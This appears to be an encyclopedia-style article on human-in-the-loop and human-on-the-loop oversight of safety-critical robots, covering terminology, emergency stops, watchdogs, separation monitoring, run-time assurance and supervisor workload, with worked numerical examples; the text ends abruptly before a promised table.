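# Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop oversight of safety-critical robots

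## Two positions for the human in a robot's control loop

Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop oversight are two ways of giving a person influence over what a robot does. With a human in the loop, the robot's action cannot take effect until the person contributes something to it, usually approval. With a human on the loop, the action goes ahead by default, but the person can stop or change it. Engineers, soldiers and regulators apply both terms to machines as different as factory arms, driverless cars and missile defences, and do not always mean the same thing by them. The difference matters most for safety-critical robots, whose failure can kill or injure someone, because it determines whether the robot acts when the person does nothing.

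### Control loops and learned controllers

A control loop is the cycle by which a robot acts on its surroundings. Sensors measure something, such as the angle of a joint or the view from a camera. A controller computes a command from the measurement, motors carry it out, and the sensors measure the result, which feeds into the next command. Most robots run several nested loops at once. The loop that holds a motor at a given angle may repeat a thousand times a second, while the loop that picks the next object to lift may repeat every few seconds. No person can take part in the fast loops, so "the loop" in "human in the loop" is nearly always one of the slower ones, and not saying which causes much confusion.

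A robot is safety-critical because of the harm it can do where it works, however simple or sophisticated its software. An arm that swings twenty kilograms through an open aisle is safety-critical even if it repeats one fixed motion. The same arm is much less so behind a locked fence, except when someone opens the gate for maintenance.

A robot's software determines how much anyone can know in advance about its behaviour. In a programmed controller, an engineer has written the rules, for instance that the arm halves its speed when a scanner reports an object within a metre. An inspector can read that rule and work out what the arm should do in a situation nobody has tried. Engineers train a learned controller from recorded data or by trial and error, which produces a neural network with a very large number of numerical weights, none of which corresponds to a rule a person could check. They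 have to run the controller to find out what it does. They then know how often it succeeded under the conditions they tested, but that record is a less reliable guide as the conditions change.

Roboticists usually call a learned controller a policy. The most capable policies for handling objects are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. According to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), these models cover only a small fraction of the behaviours that general-purpose use would require and fall well short of human-level reliability. Their opacity also makes it extremely hard to tell why a policy succeeded or failed while running, so a failure does not lead an engineer to a faulty line of code.

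In *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined leading models on BEHAVIOR1K, a benchmark of long household chores that is usually scored only on where the objects end up. An arm that slams into a cupboard door while shelving a cup can therefore score as well as one that avoids the door. The researchers argue that such scores are a poor measure of safety and may exaggerate performance, and they propose protocols that count safety violations during the task. Until such tests are routine, a person who watches the robot or approves its actions has to compensate for some of what nobody knows about its controller.

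### Where the vocabulary comes from

The idea of a person supervising a partly autonomous robot goes back to the 1960s, when engineers wanted to control machines in space despite signal delays. Researchers later applied it to undersea work. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, with particular attention to supervisory control, in which a computer runs the machine by itself for short periods under restricted conditions while a person at a distance monitors it and occasionally steers or reprograms it. For example, the operator of an experimental arm at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in those years could build up a sequence of commands for taking a nut off a bolt. The arm started only when the operator pressed a button, then carried out the whole sequence unless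 the operator took back control by pulling on the control stick or pressing stop.

The same line of work produced a ten-step scale of levels of automation, from level 1, where the computer offers no help, to level 10, where it acts on its own, ignoring the human. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) turned the scale into a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It applies the scale separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out, so a robot can rank high on perception and low on action. One of its premises is that automation changes what people do rather than merely taking work away from them.

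The terms "in", "on" and "out of" the loop became prominent through the debate on autonomous weapons. *Losing Humanity* (2012), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, sorted robotic weapons into these three categories. A human-in-the-loop weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command, a human-on-the-loop weapon does so under an operator who can override it, and a human-out-of-the-loop weapon does so without any human input. The report also counts a weapon as out of the loop if its supervision is very limited, even if somebody is formally on the loop. Its example of doubtful supervision is C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells and gives its operator about half a second to override it. The report quotes the military analyst Peter Singer, who thought few operators would challenge what they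 took to be the machine's better judgement.

The US Department of Defense made much the same distinctions in a November 2012 directive but used different terms. As Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) points out, the directive's "semi-autonomous" weapons correspond to human-in-the-loop weapons, and its "human-supervised" weapons to human-on-the-loop weapons. The directive's broadest term, "autonomous weapon system", covers both supervised and unsupervised weapons.

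Other fields have since added their own meanings. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) distinguishes three origins of "human in the loop": aviation, where the person must prevent unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential acts; and machine learning, where the person's responses become training data. Some definitions contradict the one used in the weapons debate. In *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026), "human in the loop" means that the AI drives decisions and people step in selectively, which is close to what Human Rights Watch called "on the loop". A warehouse buying a robot with "a human in the loop" therefore learns little from the phrase unless the seller explains what the robot does when the human doesn't respond.

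### Gate and switch

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines the two positions by the person's causal role rather than their place around a loop. A person is in the loop of a process if no run of the process can effectively produce its output without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if every default run produces an output, but in some possible run the person intervenes to prevent, modify or override it. A default run is one in which nobody outside the process interferes. The paper compares a human in the loop to a gate and a human on the loop to a switch.

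On the levels of automation, the test draws a line between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 the computer "executes that suggestion if the human approves", while at level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". This is one of nine equal steps on the scale, but for Baum and Laux it changes the human's role in kind, from a gate (the robot can't act without approval) to a switch (the human can only stop it). If the operator faints or the video link drops, a level-5 robot does nothing, while a level-6 robot acts once the time to veto runs out. Doing nothing is not always safe, for example when a car has stopped in the fast lane of a motorway. The same robot can also have both kinds of control. Human Rights Watch describes the South Korean SGR-1 sentry robot as unable to fire without a human command, but an engineering journal reported that it also had an automatic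 mode.

An operator who must approve every action is in the loop even if she approves without looking, because no action takes effect until she presses the button. The word "effectively" in the definition covers this case. If her consent is not required, and she watches closely but lets everything pass, she is on the loop, and her watching makes no causal difference to those actions. Baum and Laux do not call it idle, because she would have stopped a defective action. When she does intervene, she becomes necessary to that outcome, which is why intervening from on the loop can feel just like being in the loop. To be on the loop, though, she must be able to intervene. Human Rights Watch could not establish whether operators who "monitored" Germany's Mantis air-defence gun were able to override it. If they were not, they were neither in the loop nor on it.

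A person can be on the loop in three modes. In the synchronous mode, the person watches the system in real time and can intervene at once. In the asynchronous mode, the person reviews operations periodically, for instance from daily logs, and can change only what the system does afterwards. In the anticipatory mode, the person sets limits before the system runs and does not watch it run.

Oversight is synchronous, rather than asynchronous, if an intervention can arrive before the output takes effect, however long the review takes. Baum and Laux call a slow review that still precedes the effect "synchronous with latency". Their example, decisions released only after a batch review, doesn't fit well with their rule on sign-offs, because a review that must finish before release looks like a gate. The label better suits a batch that is released at a set time unless someone objects.

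Every design choice limits what a machine will do later, so anticipatory control must be distinguished from ordinary design. Baum and Laux require that it happen during the system's operational life, that it concern a particular deployment, and that the person can revise it after seeing how the system behaves. For example, a speed cap that a site manager adjusts after a week's experience qualifies, but a motor's factory-built top speed does not.

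Reviewing after the fact may well become the norm. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study that applied this taxonomy to its own setting, classed periodic review as asynchronous. It predicts that asynchronous review will spread, because one reviewer can cover far more activity without having to keep pace with the machine.

These labels describe a person's role in a particular process, and one robot runs many processes, so no single label fits a whole robot. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks for confirmation before changing lanes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes by itself in an emergency. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routing. Emergency braking is over too quickly for anyone to correct, so there the driver can have at most an anticipatory role, adjusting how sensitive the brakes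 are. *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a British guidance card on military AI, makes the same point with a radar-guided air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot decides to launch, and the missile then finds the target with its own radar and computes the intercept, so whether a human is in the loop depends on whether "the loop" means the launch or the guidance.

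### A warehouse arm under three arrangements

For example, a warehouse might use a robot arm with a learned controller to lift parcels from bins onto a conveyor, in an aisle where people also walk. An operator sees the camera image and the controller's proposed grasp on a screen. At first, the warehouse has her approve each grasp. Some months later, it instead gives her three seconds to veto each one. Later still, it takes her off live duty and has her read the logs every evening.

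| Arrangement | If she does nothing | Her position | What she can still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves each grasp | The arm stays still | In the loop | Any grasp, before it starts |
| Has three seconds to veto | The arm grasps | On the loop, synchronous | A grasp that she recognises as bad and rejects in time |
| Reviews logs each evening | The arm grasps all day | On the loop, asynchronous | A repetition, from the next shift onwards |

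When the arm needs the operator's approval before each grasp, a colleague's hand in the bin is safe if the operator sees it and withholds approval, and equally safe if she is away. But her approval covers the scene only as it looked when she pressed the button. If the colleague reaches in a second later, the arm already has permission to move, and the operator can help only if she also has a stop button. That button puts her on the loop for the arm's movement, while she remains in the loop for the choice of grasp.

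Under the veto, the same person watches the same screen, and everything from the picture's delay to the stop signal must fit within three seconds. Suppose the picture takes half a second to reach her and she needs two seconds to realise that the gripper will close on a hand. That leaves half a second for her to press the button and for the signal to reach the arm. If a second arm proposes a grasp at the same moment, she must judge both within the same three seconds. A lapse in attention is also more dangerous, because the colleague can lose a hand, whereas under approval the warehouse only handles a few fewer parcels an hour.

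One reason to move the human from in the loop to on the loop is throughput, since an arm that waits for approval can't work faster than its operator. Another is trust in the machine. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) draws on interviews with practitioners about generative AI, not robots. Nearly all of them described the human in the loop as today's default, and many expected a move to on the loop. One, speaking of the energy industry, expected people to "incrementally release the human" as trust grew. In the warehouse, the move may require changing only one setting, and the two arrangements look almost the same to the operator.

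By the time she reads the log, the arm may already have closed on somebody's wrist. She can't undo that injury, but she can lower the arm's speed, exclude the type of parcel that caused the error, ask for retraining or keep the arm out of service the next day. When she caps the speed or bars the arm from part of the aisle before a shift, she also takes on an anticipatory role, setting a limit for thousands of grasps that nobody will look at individually.

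A learned controller complicates even the approval. A conventional planner can compute the arm's whole path, display it and then follow it. Many learned controllers issue commands in short bursts as new images arrive, so no complete path exists when the operator presses the button. She approves something closer to "pick up the blue box". She is in the loop for the choice of parcel and, with a stop button in reach, on the loop for the motion, which could break a wrist. If a supplier says this arm has a human in the loop, that is true only of the choice of parcel, the less dangerous process.

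### The objection that "on the loop" promises too much

Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen argue in Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021) that the phrase does harm. They say policymakers took an engineering term for a person who could halt a system and stretched it to distance people further from the machine. The real loop includes sensors, actuators, code, old and often poor data, and the interactions among them, and no single person understands all of it. People who supervise autonomous machines get bored, remote supervisors face network delays, and skills fade as automation spreads. Most importantly, they argue, supervisors have no time to intervene. They contrast today's systems, which decide in milliseconds, with the thirty minutes available to Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that warnings of a nuclear attack were a malfunction.

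The Petrov case is more telling than they suggest. As they describe it, his job was to alert the leadership if the data supported a launch, so the alert depended on him, and he prevented it by not passing the warning on. If the alarm had gone up the chain automatically unless he cancelled it, he would have had to act on the same doubt before a deadline. The objection is right that moving from approval to veto removes the protection that hesitation gives, whatever one thinks of the terminology. But Petrov's position would have done little good without the half hour and his understanding of how such systems fail.

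Baum and Laux could reply by distinguishing a person's causal position from the capacity, information and authority to use it. The position, whether in or on the loop, is typically necessary for effective oversight but never sufficient. They reserve the term "human overseer" for someone on the loop who is systematically prepared and placed to monitor and intervene, so as to reduce the risks substantially. They read the EU's AI Act as demanding this when it requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. An operator in the loop who clicks through six hundred approvals an hour oversees nothing, and a trained colleague on the loop with a usable veto may protect people better.

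Human Rights Watch took the other approach and made the label depend on the person's capacity to supervise, so a system with only a nominal supervisor counts as having none. This stops manufacturers from using a reassuring label for such a system. But nobody can classify a system this way without first deciding how much supervision is enough, and the organisation gave no threshold. The two approaches agree in extreme cases, since Baum and Laux also decline to call a driver a meaningful synchronous supervisor of emergency braking. They differ on cases like C-RAM's half-second override, which a person can perhaps physically use but seldom will.

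People building or buying a robot will find it more useful to keep the two questions separate, because the remedies differ. If the position is wrong, the software's default has to change. If the operator cannot exercise the control her position gives her, she may need a longer window, fewer arms to watch, more training, or the right to halt the conveyor without asking a manager. She may also need a second source of information. If her screen shows only the objects that the controller has detected, and the controller has missed the hand in the bin, she will see a clear bin and a reasonable grasp, and more time will not help her.

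## Stops, monitors and fallback controllers: how they work and how fast they must be

A person in or on the loop needs equipment to carry out her decisions, such as a switch she has to hold, a button that cuts the power, or a link that carries her command. Other equipment acts when she does nothing, such as a scanner that stops a robot arm when somebody walks up. Most of this equipment performs safety functions, which *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) defines as functions that serve a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk.

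### Switches that a person has to hold

A technician teaching a robot arm a new path often has to stand within its reach, where a fence can't protect her. A hold-to-run control moves the robot only while she presses it. An enabling device allows the robot to move only while she presses it, but doesn't command the movement itself. In the three-position version, which the US workplace safety agency OSHA describes in its technical manual, the arm can move while she holds the switch in its middle position. It stops if she lets go or squeezes harder, because a startled person may clench her hand instead of opening it. During this work the arm may move no faster than 250 millimetres a second, which should be slow enough for her to get out of its way.

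The same principle applies in production. In OSHA's example, a worker steers an arm by hand as it lifts a heavy box onto a truck, and the arm moves only while she presses a hold-to-run control.

Both devices put the person in the loop more firmly than an approval button does. The technician consents continuously and can withdraw that consent at any moment by relaxing her hand, whereas the warehouse operator's approval can become outdated after she gives it. The drawback is that each moving robot fully occupies one person.

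### Emergency stops, protective stops and the three stop categories

A person triggers an emergency stop, while a safeguard such as a light curtain triggers a protective stop. The emergency stop is the basic tool of a human on the loop. According to ABB's manual for one of its industrial arms, it overrides every other control, removes power from the motors and stays active until someone resets it by hand. Whoever resets it is therefore in the loop for the restart, even if they were only on the loop before.

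Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function* tells users to treat the emergency stop as a complementary measure, not as a safeguard. A designer therefore can't leave a dangerous gap in the fence and rely on someone to press the button. The protective stop has to work without human judgement, and the person it protects may not know that the scanner has detected her.

How a robot stops matters as much as who stops it. An international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, distinguishes three categories, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises for users of its arms:

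- Category 0 removes power immediately.
- Category 1 brings the robot to rest under control and then removes power.
- Category 2 brings it to rest under control and leaves the power on.

A category 0 stop has the fewest ways to fail, since it doesn't rely on the motors or their software, but it gives up control of the path. Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains that each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path, whereas in a category 1 stop it stays on the path. Universal Robots therefore uses category 0 for detected faults and exceeded safety limits, category 1 for the emergency stop and category 2 for the protective stop. ABB's emergency stop instead defaults to category 0, though its manual lists category 1 as the preferred setting.

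A category 2 stop leaves the arm powered, so work can resume quickly, but the arm could start to move again. Rainbow Robotics' *stop category* describes the usual precaution, in which the control system monitors the held position and starts a category 0 stop if the arm shifts. According to OSHA, the arm may restart by itself once the sensors establish that nobody remains in the protected space.

### Watchdog timers

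If the radio link fails, a remote supervisor's stop button no longer works, and the robot can carry on without oversight. A watchdog timer prevents this. The supervisor's station sends the robot messages at regular intervals, and each valid message resets a countdown. If the countdown reaches zero, the robot stops or starts another fallback. Messages need a counter or a time stamp so that a faulty radio repeating an old message can't keep the robot running. Cableless control has its own standard, IEC 62745, which ISO's *Robotics*, the 2025 safety standard for industrial robots, cites as a normative reference.

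Suppose the station sends a message every 0.05 seconds and the robot waits 0.2 seconds without one before treating the link as lost. A robot moving at 2 metres a second travels 40 centimetres in that time, before it begins to brake. A shorter wait would reduce that distance, but a few lost messages would then stop the robot unnecessarily.

The watchdog checks only the link, so it does not detect that the supervisor has fainted if her computer continues to send messages. To cover that case, a designer can make the station transmit only while she holds a switch. The vehicle then stops if she lets go, collapses or loses the connection. This puts her back in the loop, and she can do little else while the vehicle moves.

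### Speed and separation monitoring

Where people and a robot share a floor, stopping the robot at every approach wastes a lot of time. Speed and separation monitoring measures how far away people are and, without a supervisor, slows or stops the robot according to the distance. The sensors are usually outside the arm. Marvel and Norcross (2016), in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, describe external observer systems built into the robot's work area.

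The technical specification ISO/TS 15066, whose content the 2025 robot standards absorbed, gives the smallest permissible distance as

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

$S_h$ is how far the person can move towards the robot before it has stopped. $S_r$ is how far the robot moves before it reacts, and $S_s$ how far it moves while braking. $C$ allows for an arm or hand that reaches into the sensing field before the sensor registers it, and the two $Z$ terms allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* (2023) replaces the first three terms with speeds and times. With steady braking, they come to

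$$(v_r + v_h)\,t_{react} + \left(\tfrac{v_r}{2} + v_h\right) t_{stop}$$

where $v_r$ and $v_h$ are the speeds of the robot and the person towards each other. The robot's speed is halved in the second part because it falls steadily to zero, while the person may keep walking.

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres a second towards an arm that moves at 1 metre a second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.3. Together, the person and the arm cover 0.89 metres before the arm stops, and adding 0.3 metres for reach and measurement error brings the required separation to about 1.2 metres. The person's walking accounts for more than half of that. If the arm has already slowed to 0.25 metres a second and can stop in 0.1 seconds, the required separation falls to about 0.66 metres. This is why many installations slow the arm when someone enters an outer zone and stop it only when they enter an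 inner one. OSHA adds that where safety depends on the lower speed, a separate safety function should check that the robot keeps to it.

A learned detector makes the reaction time harder to establish. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* (2025) points out that the distances must reflect the software's worst-case execution time. If a neural network usually answers in 0.1 seconds but sometimes takes 0.5, the arm in the example needs another metre of clearance. The paper omits the braking distance $S_s$ from its calculation because its framework aims to avoid stopping. A distance calculated this way can be used to trigger slowing down, but the installation still needs a protective stop that uses the full formula.

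### How reliable a safety function has to be

A protective stop helps only if it works when someone needs it. ISO 13849-1 grades this reliability by performance levels, which limit how often a safety function may fail dangerously, meaning that it loses its ability to protect.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | At the upper limit, one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 hours (about 14 months) |
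| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours (11 years) |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 333,000 hours (38 years) |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 1 million hours (114 years) |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 10 million hours (1,140 years) |

The hours in the table are hours of operation, and they add up across a fleet. If a company runs a thousand arms for 6,000 hours a year each, a level d function at the upper limit would fail dangerously six times a year across all the arms. A failure can injure someone only if a person needs the function before a test or self-check reveals the fault.

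According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the 2025 edition of the robot standard sets a default of level d for protective stops, enabling functions and the reduced-speed limit, but only level c for emergency stops. The lower level makes sense if other measures already protect people and the emergency stop is an extra. If a robot's only protection is a supervisor with a stop button, level c would be a weak basis for safety.

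The rates cover equipment faults, such as a stuck relay or a dead sensor. They don't cover a detector that works as built but fails to recognise a crouching person in a dark coat. A supplier could therefore truthfully claim level d for the electronics behind a learned detector that misses one person in a hundred.

### Run-time assurance: a simple controller behind a clever one

Run-time assurance checks a controller's commands before they reach the motors. It deals with dangers that a scanner that detects people does not, such as a learned controller driving a vehicle off a loading dock. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s. ASTM F3269, a standard for unmanned aircraft, is based on Simplex (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021).

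The arrangement runs as a short cycle, perhaps ten times a second:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. A monitor uses a model of the robot to predict where that command would take it by the next cycle.
3. The decision logic checks whether the predicted state belongs to a set of safe states.
4. If it does, the command goes through unaltered. If it doesn't, the robot carries out the fallback controller's command instead.

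*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) puts the switching rule compactly:

$$u_{act} = \begin{cases} u_{des} & \text{if the predicted next state is in } C_S \\ u_b & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $u_{des}$ is the learned controller's command, $u_b$ the fallback's, $u_{act}$ the one the robot obeys, and $C_S$ the safe set.

The difficult part is the safe set, because a state counts as safe only if the fallback controller, starting from there, can avoid the danger indefinitely. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. The car is in an unsafe state even though it hasn't hit anything, because nothing can prevent the crash.

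For example, a warehouse vehicle is 1.3 metres from a wall, moving towards it at 2 metres a second, and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. It needs 1 metre to stop, so it has 0.3 metres to spare. The learned controller outputs a command to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. After a tenth of a second of that acceleration, the vehicle would be 1.09 metres from the wall and need 1.21 metres to stop, so the decision logic rejects the command and applies the brakes. It would have allowed a command to hold speed, because the vehicle would then have been 1.10 metres from the wall and needed 1.00 metre to stop.

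This is how engineers can guarantee safety without understanding the neural network. If the vehicle starts in a safe state, either the proposed command leads to another safe state or the fallback takes over and, by definition, keeps the vehicle safe. The same argument applies at every later cycle. It doesn't depend on how the learned controller works, so a company can retrain the controller without repeating the safety proof. But a vehicle that brakes every few metres is safe and useless, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that the technique does not replace having some confidence in the main controller.

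Engineers can write the safe set for a vehicle approaching a wall in one line of algebra, but they often can't compute it in advance for a seven-jointed arm among moving people. The monitor can instead simulate the fallback during each cycle and check that the simulated robot stays clear of danger and ends in a state known to be safe, such as standing still in a free space. This works with more complicated machines, but longer simulations accumulate larger errors.

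It also relaxes the requirement for a verified fallback. Some engineers require proof that the fallback controller itself is safe. Others let any controller, even a neural network, generate an escape path, and have the monitor verify each path before the robot relies on it. If the next path fails the check, the robot follows the last one that passed. The safety guarantee then depends entirely on the monitor and the robot's model.

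The system also needs a rule for when the learned controller resumes control. An unlatched system returns control as soon as the danger has passed, while a latched system waits for a further condition, such as a person's approval. For example, a latched vehicle that has braked for a wall can stay stopped until a supervisor has checked the scene. The supervisor is then in the loop for the restart, although the emergency was over before she could have helped.

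The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System shows how a monitor and a fallback controller work together when the untrusted controller is a human. In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, saw the danger in time and radioed him three times to recover, but could intervene only through the student, who couldn't hear him. At about the third call, the system rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

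That system's developers ranked "prevent collisions" third among its requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. The order reflects how pilots would react to false alarms. One pilot said that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew at the ground at various angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The engineers concluded from the results that an automatic recovery would not annoy pilots if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Warehouse operators face much the same choice when they set the margin for a vehicle's monitor, because someone will find a way to turn the monitor down if the vehicle brakes too readily.

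Fallbacks can also conflict with each other. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design that deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, so an aircraft about to hit the ground may climb out of its permitted airspace. To avoid this, designers have to build one fallback that accounts for all the limits, which costs more and takes longer to develop.

### Control barrier functions

Simplex intervenes all at once. A control barrier function allows a gentler correction, by limiting how fast the robot may use up its safety margin. The designer chooses a function $h(x)$ of the robot's state $x$ that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. Every command $u$ must then satisfy

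$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

The left side is the rate at which the margin changes. The function $\alpha$ is zero when the margin is zero and increases with it. The condition therefore lets the margin shrink quickly when the robot is far from the edge, but only slowly when it is near. At the edge the margin cannot shrink at all, so the robot never crosses. Among the commands that satisfy the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the learned controller's command.

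For the vehicle and the wall, let $d$ be the distance, $v$ the speed towards the wall, $b$ the strongest braking and $u$ the acceleration. The margin is the distance left over after a full stop:

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

It changes at the rate $-v - vu/b$. If the designer picks $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$, with $\gamma$ a positive constant, the condition becomes

$$u \le b\left(\frac{\gamma h}{v} - 1\right)$$

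With $v$ = 2 metres a second, $b$ = 2 metres per second squared and $\gamma$ = 1 per second, this simplifies to $u \le h - 2$. At that speed, a vehicle 3 metres from the wall has a margin $h$ of 2 metres, so it may hold its speed but not accelerate. At the same speed, it must brake at half strength or more when it is 2 metres from the wall, and fully when it is 1 metre away. Simplex would let it continue at 2 metres a second until it was about a metre from the wall, then apply the full brakes.

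The margin has to include the speed as well as the distance $d$. The brakes change the speed at once and the distance only afterwards, so if the margin were $d$ alone, $u$ would not appear in the condition and the filter would have nothing to adjust.

Researchers disagree about which method behaves better. Hobbs and colleagues associate chatter, or rapid changes in the command, with Simplex switching. They regard the smoother output of barrier filters as an advantage, though it requires more computation. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) instead identifies chattering as a problem of barrier filters, and recommends Simplex for machines with little computing power and little time. How a team implements either method probably matters more than which one it chooses. For example, a latched Simplex system can't switch rapidly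 back and forth between controllers, and a barrier filter that updates too slowly can repeatedly overshoot and correct itself.

### What the guarantees take for granted

Each mechanism works only if certain things are true of the sensors and of the way the robot moves.

| Mechanism | Whom it serves | Assumption about sensing | Assumption about motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enabling device | Person in the loop | She notices the danger, or her hand reacts to it | The slow arm stops before it reaches her |
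| Emergency stop | Person on the loop | She notices in time and can reach the button | Stopping removes the danger |
| Watchdog timer | Remote person in or on the loop, by acting when the link fails | Fresh messages mean a working link | The robot can reach safety without the link |
| Separation monitoring | Nobody needs to supervise | The sensor detects every person within a known error | The stopping time is never worse, and people never faster, than assumed |
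| Simplex | Nobody needs to supervise | The monitor knows the robot's state and every relevant obstacle | The model predicts the next step, and the fallback performs as modelled |
| Control barrier function | Nobody needs to supervise | As for Simplex | The model gives the right rate of change, and the brakes can deliver what the filter demands |

Suppose the floor is wet and the vehicle can brake at only 1 metre per second squared instead of 2, so it needs 2 metres to stop. A Simplex monitor still set for a dry floor starts braking 1 metre from the wall, and the vehicle hits the wall at 1.4 metres per second. The safety proof was correct, but it assumed a dry floor. Hobbs and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to assume a range of possible disturbances and require safety under all of them. The vehicle then has to begin braking 2 metres from every wall, even when the floor is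 dry.

Poor sensing is harder to allow for. A designer can add a 10-centimetre margin for a scanner that is accurate to 10 centimetres, but no margin compensates for a hand that the camera system has not detected. A monitor that relies on the same neural network as the controller to perceive its surroundings will miss the same things, so the two need separate sensors or at least separate software. A later section covers experiments on how well learned detectors perform.

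The monitor can also fail, so engineers have it check that every component still sends a regular "heartbeat" signal and that incoming values are plausible. The F-16 system must not start a recovery if one of its supporting systems has failed, since a wrong altitude could make it fly a working aircraft into the ground. That rule suits an aircraft whose pilot is normally competent. A robot with an untrusted learned controller should instead go to a safe state when its monitor fails, because nothing trusted is controlling it.

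### When stopping is dangerous

All of this assumes that the fallback ends in a safe state. Engineers usually assume that a factory arm is safe when it stands still, but even then safety depends on how it stops. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* notes that the motor coasts in a category 0 stop and that outside forces can affect how it comes to rest. Gravity is one such force, so a raised arm without mechanical brakes can fall on someone below. An arm with brakes may instead keep a person's hand trapped. ABB's emergency stop leaves the manual brake-release circuits powered, which lets rescuers move the arm.

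A two-legged robot uses its motors to stay upright, so cutting the power makes it fall, and freezing its joints mid-step may well do the same. It has to reach a stable stance, or sit down, before the power goes off. A quadcopter whose motors stop 20 metres up hits the ground two seconds later at about 20 metres a second. With its motors running, a quadcopter can hover, but only until the battery runs out, so its fallback must include a place to land. An aeroplane can't hover, but Hobbs and colleagues mention circular holding patterns as its equivalent of standing still, and stable orbits as the equivalent for spacecraft.

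A car that stops in traffic may be hit by the vehicles behind it, so engineers of automated vehicles speak of a minimal risk condition. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, describes this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. The car may reach it by stopping in its lane or by a longer manoeuvre that takes it out of the traffic. A level 3 car can ask a person to take over and relies on that person to respond, whereas a level 4 car must reach the minimal risk condition even if nobody responds.

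"Minimal" means the least risk available under the circumstances, which can still be considerable. A car with a flat tyre can probably steer to the hard shoulder, but one whose cameras have failed may be unable to tell whether the next lane is free, so stopping where it is could be better. Designers therefore need several fallbacks, ordered by how much of the robot must still work, and a rule for choosing among them. The red button on a walking robot or a drone raises the same problem, because it should start a controlled descent instead of cutting the power, and that descent relies on the control system that a category 0 stop is designed not to need.

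### How much distance a human reaction costs

This example uses round numbers for illustration. A vehicle moves at 2 metres a second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. A remote supervisor needs 1.5 seconds to notice a problem, decide and press the button, and the link adds 0.2 seconds in total. The vehicle covers 3.4 metres in those 1.7 seconds and another metre while braking ($v^2/2b = 4/4$), so it stops after 4.4 metres. With an automatic stop that has a delay of 0.1 seconds, it covers 0.2 metres before braking and stops after 1.2 metres.

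If a person steps out 3 metres ahead of the vehicle, the automatic stop halts it with 1.8 metres to spare. If only the supervisor can stop it, the vehicle reaches the person at full speed before her command arrives. Brakes twice as strong would still not prevent this, because they would shorten the stopping distance only from 4.4 metres to 3.9. For the supervisor to stop the vehicle within 1.2 metres, as the automatic stop does, it would have to be travelling at no more than about 0.64 metres a second, less than half of walking pace.

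A supervisor can still prevent dangers that develop over many seconds, such as a vehicle heading for an aisle where people are unloading a lorry. In the takeover experiments reported in a later section, people took much longer than 1.5 seconds to take control.

### How many robots one person can supervise

Requests for help are a different burden from emergencies, because the robot has already stopped or otherwise made itself safe and is waiting for an answer. Suppose one supervisor serves twenty robots, and each asks for help twice an hour and needs a minute each time, on average. The forty requests keep her busy for 40 minutes of every hour, or 67% of the time. Even though she has free time each hour, some requests come while she is still dealing with another, because they arrive irregularly.

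The simplest model of this is the M/M/1 queue. It assumes that requests arrive at random, that the time each one takes varies randomly around its average (with an exponential distribution), and that one person handles them in order. If $\lambda$ is the number of requests per minute and $\mu$ the number she can handle per minute, the average wait before she turns to a request is

$$W_q = \frac{\lambda/\mu}{\mu - \lambda} = \frac{2/3}{1 - 2/3} = 2 \text{ minutes}$$

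About one request in eight waits longer than five minutes. The wait increases much faster than the number of robots:

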